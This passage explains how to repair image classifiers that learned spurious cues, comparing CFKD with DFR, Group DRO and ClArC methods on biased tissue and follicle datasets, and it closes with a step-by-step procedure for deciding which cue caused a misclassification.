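The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repairs on small, heavily biased datasets. Each had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, except the follicle set, which had roughly 1,500. In most of the datasets, a cue accompanied one or both classes 98% of the time. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of nine cases. The two studies share authors and report the same CFKD scores on five datasets, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

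A failed repair is the most useful case for judging repairs as evidence. In one version of the tissue data, 98% of the images in one class came from the same hospital, while the other class was split evenly between two hospitals. The researchers knew the cue, but the repairs had very different effects.

| Repair | What it does | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.4 | 42.1 |
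| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 81.8 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high losses | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the activations | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 75.1 | 54.9 |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images that the teacher has labelled | 75.4 | 36.2 |

With CFKD, the average accuracy didn't change and the worst group did even worse, so someone who tried only that method might have concluded that the hospital's colours were not the cause of the errors. The researchers inspected the generated images and couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

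All the repairs except CFKD need labels showing which pictures contain the cue, so the investigator must already know what the cue is. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by grouping heat maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis. This worked well for the squares, but they found no usable groups for blond hair, where the maps often clustered by background colour instead of sex. In some tissue images, the analysis picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Even the successful groupings took extensive tuning and manual sorting, and they doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could reproduce them.

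CFKD does not need cue labels, but it needs a teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the planted correlation, which an investigator would rarely have. A human expert can take its place, but must then judge many generated images.

Small samples also make the results less certain. In most datasets, the rarest groups had two validation pictures each, so a group's accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Choosing the best settings on such data is partly luck. On the follicle images, P-ClArC reached 76.6% with correct cue labels and 78.3% with less accurate labels from the heat maps. A gain of a few points after a repair may therefore mean very little.

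A repair supports a diagnosis if it helps the groups that the suspected cause should affect, does clearly better than a similar untargeted repair, and makes the network less sensitive to the cue. But the repaired network is a different network, so the investigator also needs to test the original network to show what caused the original error.

### A decision procedure

1. Check the reference label, the preparation of the image and, if possible, an intact copy of the model. Confirm that the conflicting explanations concern the same output.
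2. Write down the rival causes, the result that each predicts, and how large a difference would count as support.
3. Edit the misclassified image itself, using several replacements and a control edit. Keep and replace both suspected causes in all four combinations.
4. Repeat the test on other images with the same error, chosen by a fixed rule. Record how often the wrong class loses and how often the true class wins.
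5. Look for the same pattern in unedited photographs. If the suspected cause lies in the training data, retrain with and without the correction, from several random starts.
6. Report a cause as supported if its effect clearly exceeds that of the control, persists across replacements and appears in the image under investigation. If the error needs two cues together, report both. If either is enough, report that instead of choosing one.
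7. Report the cause as unresolved if the control edit has nearly the same effect, if the result depends on the replacement, if edited and unedited pictures point to different causes, or if there are too few images to tell. Do the same if no available test separates the causes, as can happen with reversed colours and reordered first-layer weights. List the causes that remain and the data or access that could separate them.
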